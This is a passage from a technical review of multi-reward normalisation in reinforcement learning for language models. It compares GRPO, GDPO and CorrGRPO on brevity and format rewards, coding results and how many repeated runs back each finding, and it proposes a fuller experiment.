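Verma was in the second situation, since F1 already dominated the gated sum. None of the four versions with separate normalisation beat the main one. Verma says this approach differs from NVIDIA's, but the book describes the same separate normalisation, without mentioning the final step over the batch. Verma blames correlated rewards. An agent that searches well tends to ground its answers better but also to incur higher costs, so the separate signals partly cancel. Differences in scale may explain more, because once every term has the same spread, a small penalty for an extra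 search can offset much of the credit for a right answer.

The evidence is too incomplete to support Verma's description of this as a clean negative result. Two of the four versions have no measured accuracy, one ran out of memory at about step 213, and one stopped at about step 250. The main version's best small-scale validation results came at step 750. The task itself doesn't rule out GDPO either, since *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) describes using it to train a search agent.

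The result depends heavily on whether the developer applies the weight before or after normalising. The table uses the earlier brevity bonus of 0.01 for right answers and shows the advantages before GDPO normalises them across the batch.

| Method | Four right (two brief), four wrong: brief right / long right / wrong | Eight right, four brief: brief / long |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the total | +1.01 / +0.99 / −1.00 | +1 / −1 |
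| Separate, 0.01 applied before | +2.73 / +0.42 / −1.58 | +1 / −1 |
| Separate, 0.01 applied after | +1.02 / +0.99 / −1.01 | +0.01 / −0.01 |

If the weight is applied before normalisation, normalisation removes it. Brevity then matters more than correctness in the mixed group, where a brief right answer scores 2.31 higher than a long right answer, which scores only 2.00 higher than a wrong one. GDPO's formula applies the weight after normalising within the group, which avoids the cancellation that Gwak and Ritter describe in tied groups. Normalising again over the batch can partly undo the weighting. If a quarter of the groups mix right and wrong answers and the rest are tied, the ±0.01 for brevity becomes about ±0.02.

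Some accounts of separate normalisation omit this risk. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) proposes it because a format reward that quickly reaches its maximum can dominate the total. But GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes any reward that every rollout earns. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on the tiny constant in the denominator to stabilise a reward that is nearly the same across the group. That works if the differences are tiny. But if seven of eight rollouts earn a format point, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the eighth gets −2.65 for format even if it is the only one with the right answer.

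The coding experiments in *GDPO* suggest that adding an easy reward can reduce the method's advantage in correctness. Liu and colleagues first rewarded the share of tests passed, with an extra reward for a short response if the program passed every test. Across four benchmarks, programs passed an average of 63.4% of tests under GDPO and 60.9% under GRPO. They then added a reward for any program that ran without an error, even if it failed the tests. Errors became rarer under both methods, but GDPO's average fell to 62.0% and GRPO's rose to 61.9%, which cut GDPO's lead from 2.5 percentage points to 0.1.

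In an outside comparison, Hu, Jing and colleagues (*CorrGRPO*, 2026) trained coding models of four sizes with a seven-part reward. At the three smaller sizes, models trained with GRPO and GDPO solved nearly the same share of problems, averaged over four benchmarks. At seven billion parameters, the share was 47.3% with GRPO and 48.9% with GDPO. The paper's own method did better at every size, scoring 0.8 to 4.2 points above GRPO. It keeps the summed reward but divides by a number based on the correlations between the rewards, not their sizes. In the group of eight right answers, that number is 1, so the brevity bonus changes the advantages by only ±0.005.

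### Which results rest on repeated runs

The best-supported result is GDPO's advantage in tool calling, which was measured with five runs per method. GDPO gained only 1.7 to 2.6 points of accuracy, and the developer needs the right format for this task anyway. Liu and colleagues don't report repeat runs for mathematics or code, so the decline after 400 steps and the benefit of conditioning need confirmation. Joarder and colleagues ran each configuration once, and many of Verma's runs also used a single seed. Wang reports that separate normalisation did worse than subtracting only the mean, but used only two seeds.

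The main experiments in *GDPO* also lack a model trained on correctness alone, so there's no way to tell how much the length reward reduced accuracy, or whether gating and separate normalisation fully reversed the loss. A fuller comparison would train copies of one model on the same problems with correctness alone, with a weighted length reward added, and with a gated length reward added. Each length reward would be tested with GRPO, with only the mean subtracted, and with separate normalisation followed by weighting. Correctness alone needs only two versions, because separate normalisation within the group is then the same as GRPO. That makes eight versions, or 40 runs with five seeds each. Training should continue well past step 400, and accuracy should be recorded separately for problems the model nearly always solves and those it rarely solves, since tied groups are most common in both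 cases.
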